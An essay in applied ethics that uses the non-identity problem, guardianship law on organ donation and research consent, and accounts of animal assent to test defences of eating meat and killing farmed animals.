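Suppose a government has to choose between two climate policies. Policy A cuts emissions sharply, at some cost to people alive now. Policy B mostly carries on as before. It spares the present generation that cost, but people born more than fifty years from now will have much worse lives than people would have had under Policy A, though their lives will still be worth living. Heikkinen (2025), in *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?*, uses this example to state the non-identity problem as three claims:

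1. An act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. Bringing someone into existence with a life worth living does not make that person worse off than if they had never existed.
3. Choosing Policy B is wrong.

Each claim is plausible, but they cannot all be true, because the policies affect who is born. Under different policies people take different jobs, travel to different places, meet different partners and conceive at different times, and even a slight delay brings together a different sperm and egg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Parfit asking how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. In time, nobody alive under Policy B will be someone who would have existed under Policy A. The second claim then implies that Policy B does not make these people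 worse off. The first implies that choosing it is therefore not wrong, which contradicts the third.

### A child conceived for sale

In Gregory Kavka's (1982) more disturbing version of the problem, a rich man offers a couple $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as his slave, and they sign a binding contract. Kazez (2010), in *The Ethics of Procreation*, retells the story with a couple who want the money for a yacht. The master turns out to be fairly enlightened, and the child grows up insisting that his life is worth living. Kavka calls the couple's act outrageous. But if they had refused, they would have had no child, or almost certainly a different one, so it is hard to see how signing the contract made this child worse off.

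The puzzle concerns only the couple. The master keeps the child enslaved every day and could free him tomorrow. Freeing him would make the same child better off, so the fact that he owes his existence to the couple's act does not excuse the master.

One solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Melinda Roberts, is that the contract did make the child worse off. It was physically possible for the couple to refuse the money and conceive the same child at the same moment. That would have been extremely unlikely, but before they signed, it was just as unlikely that they would conceive this particular child under the contract. The solution works only if some other choice could have given the same being a better life, and a shopper deciding whether to buy pork seems to have no such choice.

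### A defence of the buyer but not the farmer

Abelard Podgorski, in *The Diner's Defence* (2020), bases an argument for eating meat on this difference between shoppers and farmers. He grants vegetarians that animals have the same moral status and rights as humans, that death is as bad for them as for us, and that buying meat seriously harms them. Unlike some defenders of the larder argument, he does not claim that a new happy pig makes up for killing another. He still thinks that, as far as harm to animals is concerned, a shopper may buy the meat of an animal whose life was worth living.

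His argument combines two familiar excuses that he thinks fail separately. One excuse is that the shopper doesn't kill the animal, but hiring a murderer is wrong even though the person who does it doesn't kill anyone directly. The shopper also can't say that one purchase changes nothing. If one chicken sale in ten thousand leads farmers to raise another ten thousand chickens, each sale adds about one chicken on average. Higher demand also raises prices, which puts off other buyers, but Podgorski cites an estimate that each extra pound of meat someone eats still raises production by about 0.7 pounds.

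The other excuse is existence-dependence. Podgorski imagines a culture in which parents love their first two children, then have more only because they enjoy abusing them. The parents kill these later children once they are old enough to fight back. Between beatings, the children's lives are good enough that they are glad to be alive. But a child who already exists would be better off without the next beating, so the fact that he owes his life to the practice does not excuse beating him.

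Podgorski thinks the excuses succeed together, but only for the shopper. His example is a pig called Dickey, who is born because somebody decided to buy pork.

| Who chooses | Option | What happens to Dickey |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper | Do not buy pork | He never exists |
| Shopper | Buy pork | He lives, suffers and dies early |
| Farmer | Do not breed him | He never exists |
| Farmer | Breed him, confine him and kill him | He lives, suffers and dies early |
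| Farmer | Breed him and let him live | He has a longer and better life |

Dickey can complain that the farmer did not take the third option. The shopper had no such option, so Dickey has no complaint against her. Podgorski says that, in general, a being has no harm-based complaint against an act that caused it to exist if its existence is good for it and no other act would have led to its existence. Heikkinen suggests requiring only that existence be no worse for the being than never existing, which avoids having to settle whether existence can be a benefit.

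Podgorski tests the principle on a human being. You are about to buy a chocolate bar when an infallible oracle tells you that the purchase will set off a long chain of events leading to the birth of a boy named Theodore. His family will abuse him and he will die young, but he will be glad to have lived. If you don't buy the chocolate, he will never be born. Podgorski thinks buying the chocolate is not wrong. The long chain of events doesn't explain why, because buying it would clearly be wrong if Theodore were going to exist anyway and the purchase would bring him extra abuse.

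The example leaves out the important fact that someone who buys meat pays the person who does the harm. Suppose Theodore's family films the abuse, sells the films, and decides to have another child each time a certain number are sold. Buying a film seems terrible, even if each child's life is worth living. Podgorski can say that this is because the buyer is complicit in the abuse or benefits from it. He accepts that such reasons may also count against eating meat. He thinks they are generally weaker than reasons against causing harm, but in the case of the films, at least, they do not seem weak.

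His defence also covers less meat than it may seem to. He doubts that a hen in a battery cage, with as little as 67 square inches, has a life remotely worth living. He thinks the defence applies best to American beef cattle, which typically graze for about seven months. He ends by worrying that his argument could make people complacent about factory farming, which he considers a great wrong.

### Milk, a sausage roll and the climate

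Podgorski's defence assumes that farm animals live such short lives that, by the time a farmer responds to a change in demand, the animals affected will mostly be ones that do not exist yet. Heikkinen points out that this is not true of dairy cows. A cow has to give birth to produce milk. She usually has her first calf at about two and can go on producing milk until she is between four and six, so demand for milk has time to reach the farmer while she is alive. He is then likely to have her inseminated again. She does not owe her existence to that pregnancy, so she can complain about it and about the shopper whose money encouraged it. Heikkinen concludes that vegetarians who eat cheese are avoiding the wrong product, because on Podgorski's principle milk is worse than meat.

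A milk drinker might answer that she is doing the cow a favour, because without her purchases the farmer would send the cow to slaughter. Heikkinen replies that if we have a duty to save cows, it would be oddly convenient if that duty required us to buy milk but not to block the trucks that take animals to slaughter. The same point about timing applies to some pork, because breeding sows live for about one and a half to two years, long enough for demand for pork to result in extra litters. So even if Dickey has no complaint against the shopper, his mother may have one.

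How serious these complaints are depends on how bad a forced pregnancy is for a cow or a sow. Heikkinen treats it as a grave wrong because Podgorski has granted that animals have the same moral status as humans. Under Podgorski's principle, someone who thinks insemination bothers a cow only slightly would still have to rank milk below beef, but could more easily think the benefits of milk outweigh the harm.

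Podgorski's concessions also imply that we have duties to animals on their way to slaughter. He agrees that farmers wrong these animals, and we would normally have a duty to help humans in that position if we could. Heikkinen imagines someone who permissibly buys a sausage roll for breakfast and is then obliged to vote for a ban on slaughter in a referendum later that day. If our duties of rescue are stricter, the buyer may have to storm a slaughterhouse. These implications are consistent with Podgorski's argument, but few defenders of eating meat would welcome them.

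Heikkinen next objects that Podgorski has to deny that choosing Policy B is wrong. Podgorski's defence relies on the first two of the three claims, so he must reject the third. The same reasoning would weaken our duties to leave later generations clean air and working democratic institutions, and Heikkinen thinks no defence of meat justifies that.

Podgorski accepts the conclusion but suggests that buying meat may differ from the most troubling cases. A woman deciding which of two children to conceive can have only one, whereas a diner can order one steak today and the other next week. The woman also intends to create someone, while the diner only foresees that a cow will come into existence. Heikkinen answers that a government choosing a climate policy does not intend to create anyone either, which seems right. Heikkinen also says that money spent on one steak cannot be spent on anything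 else, including a sanctuary for farm animals, so the diner is always choosing between different sets of future beings. But this is true of nearly everything people buy, so it could show that most shopping is open to criticism. Heikkinen partly accepts this, suggesting that we should adjust our habits in favour of better-off future beings when doing so is not too demanding.

### Farms without farmers

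Heikkinen suspects that Podgorski's defence appeals to people because it lets them blame farmers for whatever troubles them about meat. To test this, Heikkinen imagines a farm with nobody to blame. A customer clicks a button, and a machine prints a fertilised egg without using any living hen. The chicken that hatches grows so fast that it has health problems, but its life is just worth living. After a few weeks its heart stops, because its designers made it only just strong enough to last that long. Robots deliver the meat. Nobody could have given that chicken a better life, because a different design would have produced a different chicken. If Podgorski is right, nobody has wronged it, but Heikkinen expects readers to be troubled anyway.

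Some of that unease may come from doubt that such a sick bird has a life worth living. Heikkinen's last case makes this doubt harder to rely on, because it involves children, whom society breeds for their kidneys. They live in something like a kindergarten, where carers meet all their physical needs, but their diseases cause periods of serious pain, and they all die at seven without anyone killing them. Their lives are worth living, and they would not exist if nobody wanted their kidneys.

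Podgorski's principle implies that the children have no complaint against those who create them or those who receive their organs. Worse, if such farms were cheap, people dying of kidney disease might have a complaint against a society that refused to build them, a conclusion Heikkinen calls absurd.

Podgorski's supporters can ask why the kidney farm seems monstrous when buying Theodore's chocolate does not. Heikkinen thinks we are probably wrong about the chocolate, perhaps because it seems too demanding to blame anyone for such an ordinary purchase. Heikkinen's other possible answer is that Theodore's birth is a side effect, whereas the kidney farm uses children as means to other people's ends. But that would also be a serious objection to meat if animals have the same moral status as humans. Podgorski could avoid this objection by saying that only humans have a right not to be used as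 means, but he would then have to defend a difference in moral status, which his argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

Some years earlier, Jeff McMahan described a gentler version of the automated farm in *Eating animals the nice way* (2008). He imagines animals whose genes cause them to die suddenly, in good health, at the age when their meat tastes best. Farmers would keep the animals contented and collect their bodies. Nobody would kill them, and none of them could have lived longer. McMahan finds it hard to see what could be wrong with this.

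Neither Heikkinen's farm nor McMahan's has a slaughterman to blame, so people who object only to Heikkinen's chickens are probably objecting to the birds' poor health. Those who object to both farms may dislike the idea of designing a creature to die for our convenience.

McMahan has doubts of his own because he thinks the same scheme would be wrong with people. He imagines a society that allows no population growth but has too few donor organs. It makes an exception for people whose genes will kill them at fifty but leave healthy organs, which doctors would use only with their consent. He does not think the scheme violates these people's rights. If every child a couple could have would inherit such a gene, it would not be wrong for the couple to have a child. He considers whether the scheme is wrong because society could create longer-lived people instead, but those people would add to the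 population without relieving the shortage. It might be wrong to create people who are everyone else's equals but have shorter lives, but he doubts that this inequality is bad enough to explain why the scheme seems wrong.

McMahan also asks how we would react if the gene had arisen by chance. We would want to help parents avoid passing it on to their children, but we might welcome it in cattle. This suggests that people see a difference between the cases, though he is unsure whether to trust that reaction.

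### Accepting the conclusion

The philosopher David Boonin thinks we should accept that choices like the one for Policy B are not wrong. In one of his cases, which Woollard describes in a review, a woman called Wilma can conceive now and have a blind child, or first take a tiny pill for two months and have a different child, who can see. Most people think she should wait. Boonin argues that if the blind child's life would be worth living, she does nothing wrong by conceiving now.

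Boonin (2019) admits that this is hard to believe. In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, he describes the problem as a set of seemingly plausible premises that lead to an implausible conclusion. He argues that accepting the conclusion is more satisfactory than rejecting a premise, partly because the alternatives lead to results that are even harder to accept. He also suggests why we resist the conclusion. When someone's life goes badly because of another person's act, that act has usually made them worse off. We are so used to this that we see a victim even in the rare cases where there isn't one.

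The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers have kept this distinction in mind for decades and still think it wrong to use up the resources of future generations. This is a good reason to doubt Boonin's explanation, though not proof that the intuition is right. His reasoning may also prove too much. According to *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, it implies that creating a person whose life would not be worth living can be permissible too.

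### Other explanations of the wrong

Many philosophers reject the first claim instead, and say that an act can be wrong because it makes the world worse, even if it makes nobody worse off. This explains what is wrong with Policy B and with Wilma's choice. In farming, it would count against breeding sickly chickens when healthy ones could be bred instead. But a theory that simply adds up welfare may also favour the 10,000 cages over the sanctuary.

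Others drop the comparative definition of harm. For Elizabeth Harman, an act harms someone if it causes pain, disease, disability or death. By this definition the shopper harms Dickey, since her purchase leads to his suffering as well as his birth. But parents also cause their children some pain by having them, so anyone who accepts the definition must still say when the good in a life justifies the harm that comes with it. Shiffrin's distinction between rescue and pure benefit is one attempt to do this.

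Kavka's couple may do wrong because of how they treat the child rather than because of how his life turns out. One version of this view is that everyone has a right not to be born a slave. But then enslaved parents who cannot free their children would violate that right by having a child, and few people would condemn them. Liberto's account avoids this result by appealing to exploitation, since the couple take unfair advantage of their child in a way that enslaved parents do not.

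This explanation applies more easily to the farmer than to the shopper. Somebody else will eat the pig that the shopper's money brings into existence, so it is unclear whether she uses it as a means to anything. But the customer of the automated farm eats the chicken she ordered, and the patient receives a kidney from a child who was bred to supply one. This may be why those two cases are more disturbing than ordinary shopping.

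### Why the excuse does not extend to killing

Even if Podgorski and Boonin are right, their arguments excuse only acts that a being needed in order to exist. The legal scholar Jeff Skopek contrasts breeding pugs with slaughtering cattle in *Created To Be Killed with Jeff Skopek*, an episode of the podcast Taboo Trades. A pug may struggle to breathe, but breeders could not have given that pug a life without the problem. They could only have bred a different dog or none. Skopek came to see slaughter as different because people do it to a cow that is already alive, so we can object to it even if we cannot say what is wrong with breeding pugs. The same is true of a painful experiment on a mouse that a laboratory bred for the purpose.

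McMahan argues that whether an act is permissible depends on the reasons for it at the time, not on whether it belongs to a useful policy. This is his answer to a farmer who might say that breeding and killing are parts of one practice that is, as a whole, good for the animal. His example is nuclear deterrence. Suppose that a country could permissibly build a device that would automatically destroy an enemy who attacked first, because the device would very probably prevent an attack. The country might also be permitted to threaten retaliation without building the device. But if the enemy attacked anyway, carrying out the threat would be wrong, since killing millions of people would no longer prevent anything.

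The breeder of the animals that die on schedule makes one choice, which gives them life and limits its length, whereas the farmer of ordinary livestock makes a second choice after the animal exists. The farmer could not avoid the problem by signing a contract before he bred the pig, as Kavka's couple did before they conceived their child, because somebody at the slaughterhouse would still have to kill an animal that could otherwise go on living.

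A pig born this spring may owe its existence to the sale of last year's pigs, because the farm would have closed without it. If so, the new pig cannot complain on its own behalf that the farmer killed them. But last year's pigs could complain, and the new pig's birth did not depend on its own death.

### Beings who were already there

The non-identity problem does not arise for the first people in Alfino's village, because they existed before the superior species found them. A villager whom the species saves from starving at 30 has no complaint about being fed, but killing her at 60 is a separate act, since the species could feed her without later killing her.

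A single act can also both rescue and harm someone. Suppose the species' only food contains a slow poison that will kill her at 60. Feeding her gives her thirty more years, and nobody could have given her more. She has no more reason to complain than a patient who loses a leg in an operation that saves his life. But if the species also has safe food and gives her the poisoned kind so that it can eat her later, she has a serious complaint, even though she is better off than if she had starved.

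The founders' grandchildren, unlike the founders, owe their existence to the bargain, because they would never have been born if the village had starved. By Podgorski's principle, they therefore cannot complain, on their own behalf, that the species offered the bargain or that their grandparents accepted it. They can still complain when the species comes for them in old age.

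## What can stand in for consent: guardians, assent and refusal

When the species comes for an ageing villager, she can complain, or she can waive her complaint and go. An infant, a ewe or a man who has never been able to understand a deal can do neither, so someone else has to decide what may happen to them. Judges and doctors have worked out rules for such decisions about humans, and these rules are good evidence of how much people think a guardian may give up on another's behalf.

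### What she would have chosen, or what is good for her

American courts have mostly used two standards. Under substituted judgement, a guardian tries to make the decision the person would have made if she had been able to. Under the best-interests standard, he chooses what is best for her, whether or not she would have chosen it. If an unconscious patient's religion forbade blood transfusions, a guardian using substituted judgement would refuse one for her, while a guardian using best interests would probably accept it.

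Substituted judgement began as a rule about money. In *Strunk v. Strunk* (1969), the Court of Appeals of Kentucky traced it to an English case of 1816 about whether a needy brother could be supported from the estate of a man legally classed as a lunatic. In 1840 the Lord Chancellor granted a retired servant a pension from the estate of his former employer, an earl who had lost his reason. The Lord Chancellor had no evidence of the earl's wishes but was satisfied that the earl would have approved.

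The standard makes most sense for someone who once had values that others can discover. Illinois judges adopted it for deciding whether to stop feeding patients who would never regain awareness, because they did not want anyone else to judge whether such a patient's life was good enough to continue. They required clear and convincing evidence of what the patient would have wanted, based on what she had said or how she had lived.

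No such evidence could exist for Joseph Saikewicz, the patient in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977). He was 67, had a mental age of under three and had lived in state institutions since 1923. He communicated by gestures and grunts. In April 1976 doctors found he had incurable leukaemia. Chemotherapy gave him a 30 to 40 percent chance of remission, which would probably last 2 to 13 months. Without it he would die within weeks or months, probably without pain. The drugs would make him very ill. He could not understand why, so staff would probably have to restrain him during drips lasting up to 24 hours a day.

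Most people with Saikewicz's disease choose chemotherapy. The judges thought this was a poor guide to what Saikewicz would choose, because those people know what the pain is for. They suggested it would be fairer to ask how many people would accept treatment if they knew only that it would hurt, that they would be taken to a strange place and might be tied down, and that they could not understand the benefits. The judges held that the decision should be the one Saikewicz would make if he were competent, but that it should take into account that he was not competent and never would be. They applied this test and approved withholding chemotherapy. He died without pain that September, before they published their reasons.

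The decision was humane, but it is hard to say whose choice the test describes. A competent Saikewicz would have understood the drip and might have accepted it, as most people do. To reach the opposite answer, the judges had to imagine a competent Saikewicz who remembers that the man in the bed will understand nothing. He would be deciding for someone with a very different mind, and would have to ask how much the treatment would hurt that man and how much time it might give him. A guardian asks the same questions under the best-interests standard, as the ewe's ideal adviser did. The guardian whom the lower court appointed for Saikewicz had already recommended against treatment for much the same reasons, saying that withholding it was in his best interests.

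The judges talked about choice because competent patients may refuse chemotherapy, and they thought that always imposing it on patients who cannot refuse would treat those patients as having less worth. This is a good argument for letting guardians refuse treatment, but it does not make a guardian's refusal the patient's own. Wisconsin's highest court later took a simpler approach, holding in a 1992 case that best interests is the appropriate standard for people who were never competent, according to LexPlug's summary, *In Matter of Guardianship of LW*.

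### A kidney for a brother

The judges' choice of standard made little practical difference in Saikewicz's case because only his own interests were at stake. The choice matters more when someone else stands to gain.

Tommy Strunk, who was 28, was dying of kidney disease. His brother Jerry, who was 27 and had a mental age of about six, lived in a state institution. Doctors tested the family and found that only Jerry was a suitable living donor. Their mother asked the courts to let surgeons take one of Jerry's kidneys, and the Court of Appeals of Kentucky agreed by four votes to three.

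The majority discussed the old cases about gifts of money but relied on a finding that Jerry would benefit. He depended on Tommy and often asked when he was coming to visit. Their parents were in their fifties, and once they died, Tommy would be Jerry's only close relative. A psychiatrist expected Tommy's death to be extremely traumatic for Jerry. The operation was fairly safe. Doctors put the immediate risk of removing a healthy person's kidney at about 0.05 percent, and compared the added danger over the next few years to driving 16 miles every working day.

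Judge Steinfeld dissented, partly because he could not forget a government that had experimented on human bodies. He thought predictions of psychological trauma were very uncertain and wanted conclusive proof that a donor like Jerry would benefit significantly.

Six years later, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin refused a similar request (*In Re Guardianship of Pescinski*, 1975). Richard Pescinski was 39 and had been in a mental hospital since 1958 with catatonic schizophrenia. His sister Elaine, who had six young children, had lost both kidneys and was getting weaker on dialysis. Another sister, Richard's guardian, asked for permission to give Elaine one of his kidneys. The trial judge thought it "inescapable" that Richard would consent if he were competent, but believed the court had no power to approve the operation. The Supreme Court agreed that the trial court lacked this power, because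 Richard had not consented and nobody had shown that he would benefit.

Justice Day, who dissented, called the benefit to Jerry Strunk "pretty thin soup". He thought the court should rely openly on what Richard would have wanted. By allowing only what benefited Richard, he argued, the majority condemned him to take without ever giving, whereas a court using substituted judgement would assume the goodness of his nature.

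The case also involved a competent brother, Ralph Pescinski, a dairy farmer with ten children, who had declined to be a donor. He said that nobody else could run the farm and that his duty was to his family, and he also had health problems. Nobody suggested forcing him. If Ralph could decently refuse, Richard might have refused too. Richard had no farm or children, but concluding from this that he would have agreed assumes he was willing to give whatever he could spare. The judges' opinions mention nothing he had said or valued before his illness that would support this assumption.

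In *Curran v. Bosze* (1990), the Illinois Supreme Court considered potential donors who were too young to have settled values. Jean Pierre Bosze, who was 12, had leukaemia and needed a bone marrow transplant. His father wanted doctors to test his three-and-a-half-year-old twins by another woman, Nancy Curran, and to take marrow from them if they matched. The twins had met Jean Pierre twice, for about two hours each time, and did not know he was their half-brother. Their mother refused because of the pain and a risk, which doctors put at 1 in 10,000, of life-threatening complications from the anaesthetic (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

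The father argued that the twins would agree if they were competent. The judges replied that nobody can discover an intention that does not exist, and that predicting what a small child would choose as an adult is guesswork, so they applied the best-interests standard. They held that a parent may agree to a donation only if the parent knows the risks, someone the child trusts will support the child through it, and the child already has a close relationship with the sick brother or sister. A donor gains nothing physically, so any benefit must come from that relationship. The twins had no such relationship with Jean Pierre, and the only adult who had ever looked after them opposed the operation. The judges refused to order it, and Jean Pierre died that November.

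The Illinois judges also reviewed earlier cases, including two in which courts had allowed a transplant, one between seven-year-old identical twins in Connecticut and the other from a mentally disabled 14-year-old girl to her brother in Texas. Whatever the judges in these cases said about substituted judgement, they approved a donation only when they thought the donor would benefit. Some may have exaggerated the benefit because they wanted to save a life, but even they did not think the patient's need alone justified the donation.

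### Research that offers a child nothing

American research rules are a little more permissive than a standard that lets guardians accept only what is best for the child. Under that standard, no parent could let a healthy toddler give a blood sample for a study. *Do U.S. Regulations Allow More than Minor Increase over Minimal Risk Pediatric Research?* notes the widely held view that children should take part in research that offers them no benefit only if the risks are low.

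The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has rules for the research on children that it conducts or supports. A review board may approve a study that poses no more than minimal risk, roughly that of daily life or a routine check-up, if the researchers make adequate arrangements to ask for a parent's permission and the child's assent. The eCFR's *Research involving greater than minimal risk and no prospect of direct benefit*, as it stood in June 2026, limits riskier studies that offer the child no prospect of direct benefit. The risk may be only a minor increase over minimal. The procedure must resemble what the child would experience anyway, for example in medical care, and the study must be likely to produce vitally important knowledge about a disorder or condition that the child has. Both parents must normally give permission.

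The one exception to these limits is that the Secretary of HHS, after consulting experts and the public, may approve a study that could help with a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. The rule sets no fixed ceiling on risk for such studies, but it requires them to follow sound ethical principles and to arrange for parental permission and the child's assent.

HHS defines assent as a child's positive agreement, so a child who just doesn't object has not assented. The review board decides whether the children in a study are mature enough to be asked. It may let researchers proceed without assent if the study offers a child an important health benefit that is not available elsewhere. A child's refusal therefore counts most when the research is meant to benefit other people.

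### Animals that are free to refuse

Pepper and Healey give animals' assent a similar role. They deny that animals can consent, but they think that when an animal has a right to decide something for itself, its refusal can be as decisive as a competent patient's.

On their account, an animal assents when its behaviour shows that it willingly accepts something. A rat called Marley, for example, climbs onto her companion's open hand when he invites her to sit inside his shirt. Unlike a person who consents, she does not mean to waive any right. But because she is willing, he does not violate her right by picking her up. An animal dissents by struggling, hiding or refusing to go along.

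Assent makes an interaction permissible only if the animal gives it voluntarily and understands enough about what it is accepting. The animal must have a real opportunity to refuse, without any threat of violence or deprivation. The more is at stake, the stronger the evidence of willingness has to be. A horse that stands still may be assenting to a stroke on the neck, but standing still is not enough to show it is willing to be ridden. People should also judge by what the individual animal does, not by what others of its kind have enjoyed. Someone who meets an unfamiliar dog should crouch down and let it approach before touching it.

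It remains unclear how much coercion would make assent invalid. Pepper and Healey leave this question open, but they suggest that a dog can reluctantly assent to a bath to avoid being banished to the kitchen, and the prospect of banishment looks like a mild threat of deprivation.

Their fullest example is Hubert, a stray cat in a Canadian winter. A man called Dan invites Hubert in for food and warmth and lets him leave whenever he likes. Hubert usually comes in, but sometimes he prefers to sit in the snow. Pepper and Healey think that because Hubert knows what life outside is like, Dan would violate his right by carrying him indoors, even though Hubert might get frostbite or be hit by a car if he stays out.

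Then a virus starts killing the local cats. Dan can protect Hubert only by catching him and having him vaccinated, and Hubert resists. Pepper and Healey allow Dan to go ahead. Hubert cannot understand what the virus or the vaccine would do, so his refusal is not decisive. It still matters, because being caught will distress him and because getting what he wants may be good for him in itself. In a less serious case, these considerations might outweigh the benefit of treatment. If a cat who is terrified of the vet needs an operation only to relieve minor discomfort, his owner should perhaps leave him alone.

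People could use the same approach when they want something from an animal. Suppose researchers want to scan a pet dog's brain while it is awake. They train it with treats to lie still in the machine, leave it unrestrained and stop whenever it climbs out. The dog knows nothing about the research, but it knows what lying in the scanner is like and can end the session. Its assent seems good enough for the scan, but it would not be good enough for an injection that might damage its kidneys a year later, because the dog could not connect the two. For animals that live in laboratories, Pepper and Healey think assent is generally irrelevant, because confining them there and using them as test subjects already fails to respect them. At least the objection to confinement does not apply to a pet that goes home after the scan.

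The dog gets treats for lying still, which one might call an exchange. In *Can Animals Contract?*, Enman-Beech (2023) argues that some animals can enter contract-like relationships of reciprocal exchange and can, in a certain sense, consent to parts of them. But he warns that people use the idea of contract to make exploitation seem legitimate, and that this danger may outweigh any benefit of applying the idea to animals. Some scholars want to treat animals as workers who deserve protections and benefits. Enman-Beech advises them to resist treating that work as a matter of contract, just as advocates for human workers resist it.

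Palmer had a similar worry about describing domestication as a contract. Enman-Beech allows that animals can consent to parts of an exchange, which also matters for survival bargains. A sheepdog may willingly round up a flock for food and praise. If the farmer plans to shoot it when it goes lame, its willingness does not extend to that part of the arrangement, because it does not know about the plan.

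### Whether any of this could license a killing

Nobody designed these standards with slaughter in mind, but they can be applied to it.

Substituted judgement gives a defender of killing little help, even though people do sometimes want to die for others. Suppose that a woman in a coma had often said she would give her heart to save her daughter. We would have good evidence of what she would choose, but surgeons would still not take the heart of a living patient. In *Strunk*, the majority quoted two doctors who found it inconceivable that anyone would remove a vital organ other than a kidney from a healthy living donor. Surgeons now take part of the liver too, but not a heart. If even her actual consent would not permit the operation, her hypothetical consent cannot permit it either. Someone who thinks that actual consent would be enough still has no such evidence of what Jerry Strunk or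 a ewe would choose.

The best-interests standard could allow a vet to kill a ewe in incurable pain. But it allows a guardian to consider other people's needs only when meeting them would also benefit the one he represents. Tommy's survival was supposed to benefit Jerry because Jerry would go on seeing him. If surgeons had taken Jerry's heart instead, Jerry would have died and could not have seen Tommy again. So however much Jerry loved his brother, the reasoning that justified taking his kidney cannot justify killing him.

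The research rules help the defender a little more, because they let guardians accept some burdens purely for the sake of others. But this permission is acceptable only because of how much it limits the burden, so a farmer could not fairly say that it concedes the principle and leaves only the amount to argue about. Parents may agree to a blood test because the child's life will go on much as before. By this standard, a shepherd could shear a ewe for the wool even if shearing did not benefit her, but he could not have her killed. Even the exception for serious problems, which has no fixed upper limit, would hardly allow a study that killed healthy children on purpose.

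Assent cannot justify slaughter either. A pig that follows a bucket of food up a ramp may be assenting to the walk, but it does not know where the ramp leads. Dan overrode Hubert's struggles for Hubert's own good, and Pepper and Healey stipulate that only Hubert would be at risk without the vaccine. When an animal cannot make a decision for itself, people may consider what is good for it, and being slaughtered is not good for a healthy pig. A farmer therefore cannot rely on Dan's case to override a pig's struggles, even if the pig cannot understand slaughter and its struggles have no more authority than Hubert's. People might also be justified in killing a rabid dog to protect a child, but then they would be defending the child from the dog, not using the dog for the child's benefit.

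The view that a guardian could never agree to a killing is hardest to defend when the killing is a condition of rescue. Suppose a ewe will starve this winter unless a shepherd feeds her, and he will do so only if he can slaughter her when she is six. No one else will take her. A guardian who cared only about her should probably accept, as her ideal adviser might. The guardian would then have agreed, for her sake, to a killing that benefits someone else.

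The guardian's agreement would be worth less to the shepherd than it seems. By the time the ewe turns six, she has already had the years of grazing, so her own good gives the guardian no reason to hand her over. If he had saved a child from famine on the same terms, most people would expect him to hide the child. The shepherd could reply that if guardians always broke such agreements, nobody would offer them, and other animals would starve. This is a serious point, but a guardian who gave up the ewe for the sake of those other animals would no longer be acting for her.

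The guardian must also be independent of the person who stands to gain. HHS requires an advocate for each child in state care who takes part in the riskier kinds of research that offer the child no benefit. The advocate must have no other connection to the researchers or to the organisation that acts as guardian. Richard Pescinski's guardian was the sister who wanted his kidney for Elaine, but the court had also appointed someone else to speak for him in the case, and that person refused. A farmer who says he accepted the terms on his pigs' behalf is not independent, because he also gains from those terms.

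## Where the comparison with farmed animals fails

A guardian with no stake in the meat would still have to negotiate over a real farm, which differs in many ways from Alfino's village and Hoel's planet. Defenders of farming rely on the story of the village, and critics rely on the story of the aliens. Some differences make a comparison fail because the farm lacks the feature that made the story's conclusion convincing. Others don't undermine the comparison and change only what an acceptable deal would have to offer.

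### Differences that defeat the comparison with rescue

The villagers had a strong interest in the superior species' offer because they were about to starve, but no pig has an interest in a farmer's decision to start breeding pigs. As McMahan points out, an individual has no interests until it exists, and a pig then has an interest in staying alive.

This difference helps the critics of farming. It does not affect the comparison with Hoel's captives, most of whom the aliens bred, but that comparison helps a farmer only if it is permissible for the aliens to eat the captives.

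The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks breeding also gives the farmer a defence. In *Food and Farming* (2022), he argues that because people control a farmed animal's life from beginning to end, they should judge the whole life and not just the slaughter. If the life was good enough, he approves of farming that ends in killing. He grants that the farmer can still reconsider on the day of slaughter, which leaves the defence open to McMahan's objection that each act needs its own justification when it is done.

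Farm animals' dependence on people also has a different cause. The villagers depend on the superior species because their environment made them helpless, whereas breeders made the modern chicken helpless. According to the National Chicken Council's *1925 to Present*, an American broiler (a chicken raised for meat) took 112 days to reach 2.5 pounds in 1925 and 47.4 days to reach 6.57 pounds in 2024, so it grew about six times as fast in 2024. Browning and Veit (2020), in *Is Humane Slaughter Possible?*, note that this rapid growth gives the birds painful leg problems as they try to support their own weight.

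A farmer might argue that killing his animals is kinder than releasing them, because they could not survive in the wild, and that once they are dead he may as well eat them. McMahan answers that anyone who creates a vulnerable and dependent individual arguably takes on a duty to look after it, so the farmer should either arrange that care or not breed the animal. This difference also helps the critics, although a farmer can reduce the problem by choosing hardier breeds.

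Defenders often add that farming saves whole species from extinction. But as with Pollan's count of dogs, a benefit to a species does not compensate its members. The villagers at least care about their children's future and their way of life, whereas a ewe presumably does not care whether sheep will exist in a hundred years. McMahan doubts that a species has any special value apart from its members. In a passage that the think tank IEET quotes, he says he sees no reason to think that donkeys, as a group, have a value that mules lack just because donkeys can produce fertile offspring.

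Godfrey-Smith is more troubled by the possible loss. He supports an animal charity whose advertisements wish pigs a kinder world, but notes that such a world would probably contain very few pigs. He admits that his unease may be partly an aesthetic preference for a planet with many kinds of life, and imagines an animal replying that it is the one who has to live there.

The villagers can also bargain. They can ask for a later death or an exemption for parents with young children, check whether the species keeps its word, and rebel if it doesn't. We trust that the terms they accept are tolerable partly because they can do these things. A pig can squeal and push against a gate, but it cannot say what would satisfy it or organise with pigs on other farms. If the farmer halves its space, it cannot hold him to the original deal or leave. Laws and inspectors can protect the pig, but its presence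 on the farm still does not count as acceptance. So the villagers' agreement is no evidence that the pig's treatment is fair, however good that treatment is.

### The terms on present farms

A defender could give up the appeal to agreement and rely only on what the animals gain. The terms then matter a great deal, and on most farms they are much worse than in the stories. Hoel's kinder aliens let humans live to 60. The natural lifespans below and the usual slaughter ages for pigs and cattle come from McMahan (2015), *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*. The slaughter age for chickens is the National Chicken Council's figure for 2024.

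| Animal | Possible lifespan | Usual age at slaughter | Same share of an 80-year human life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler chicken | About 8 years | 47 days | About 16 months |
| Pig | About 15 years | 6 months | 2 years and 8 months |
| Beef cattle | 30 to 35 years | 3 years | 7 to 8 years |

A villager who dies at 60 instead of 80 has lived three-quarters of her lifespan. A chicken that lived for the same fraction of its lifespan would live for six years, and a pig for more than eleven.

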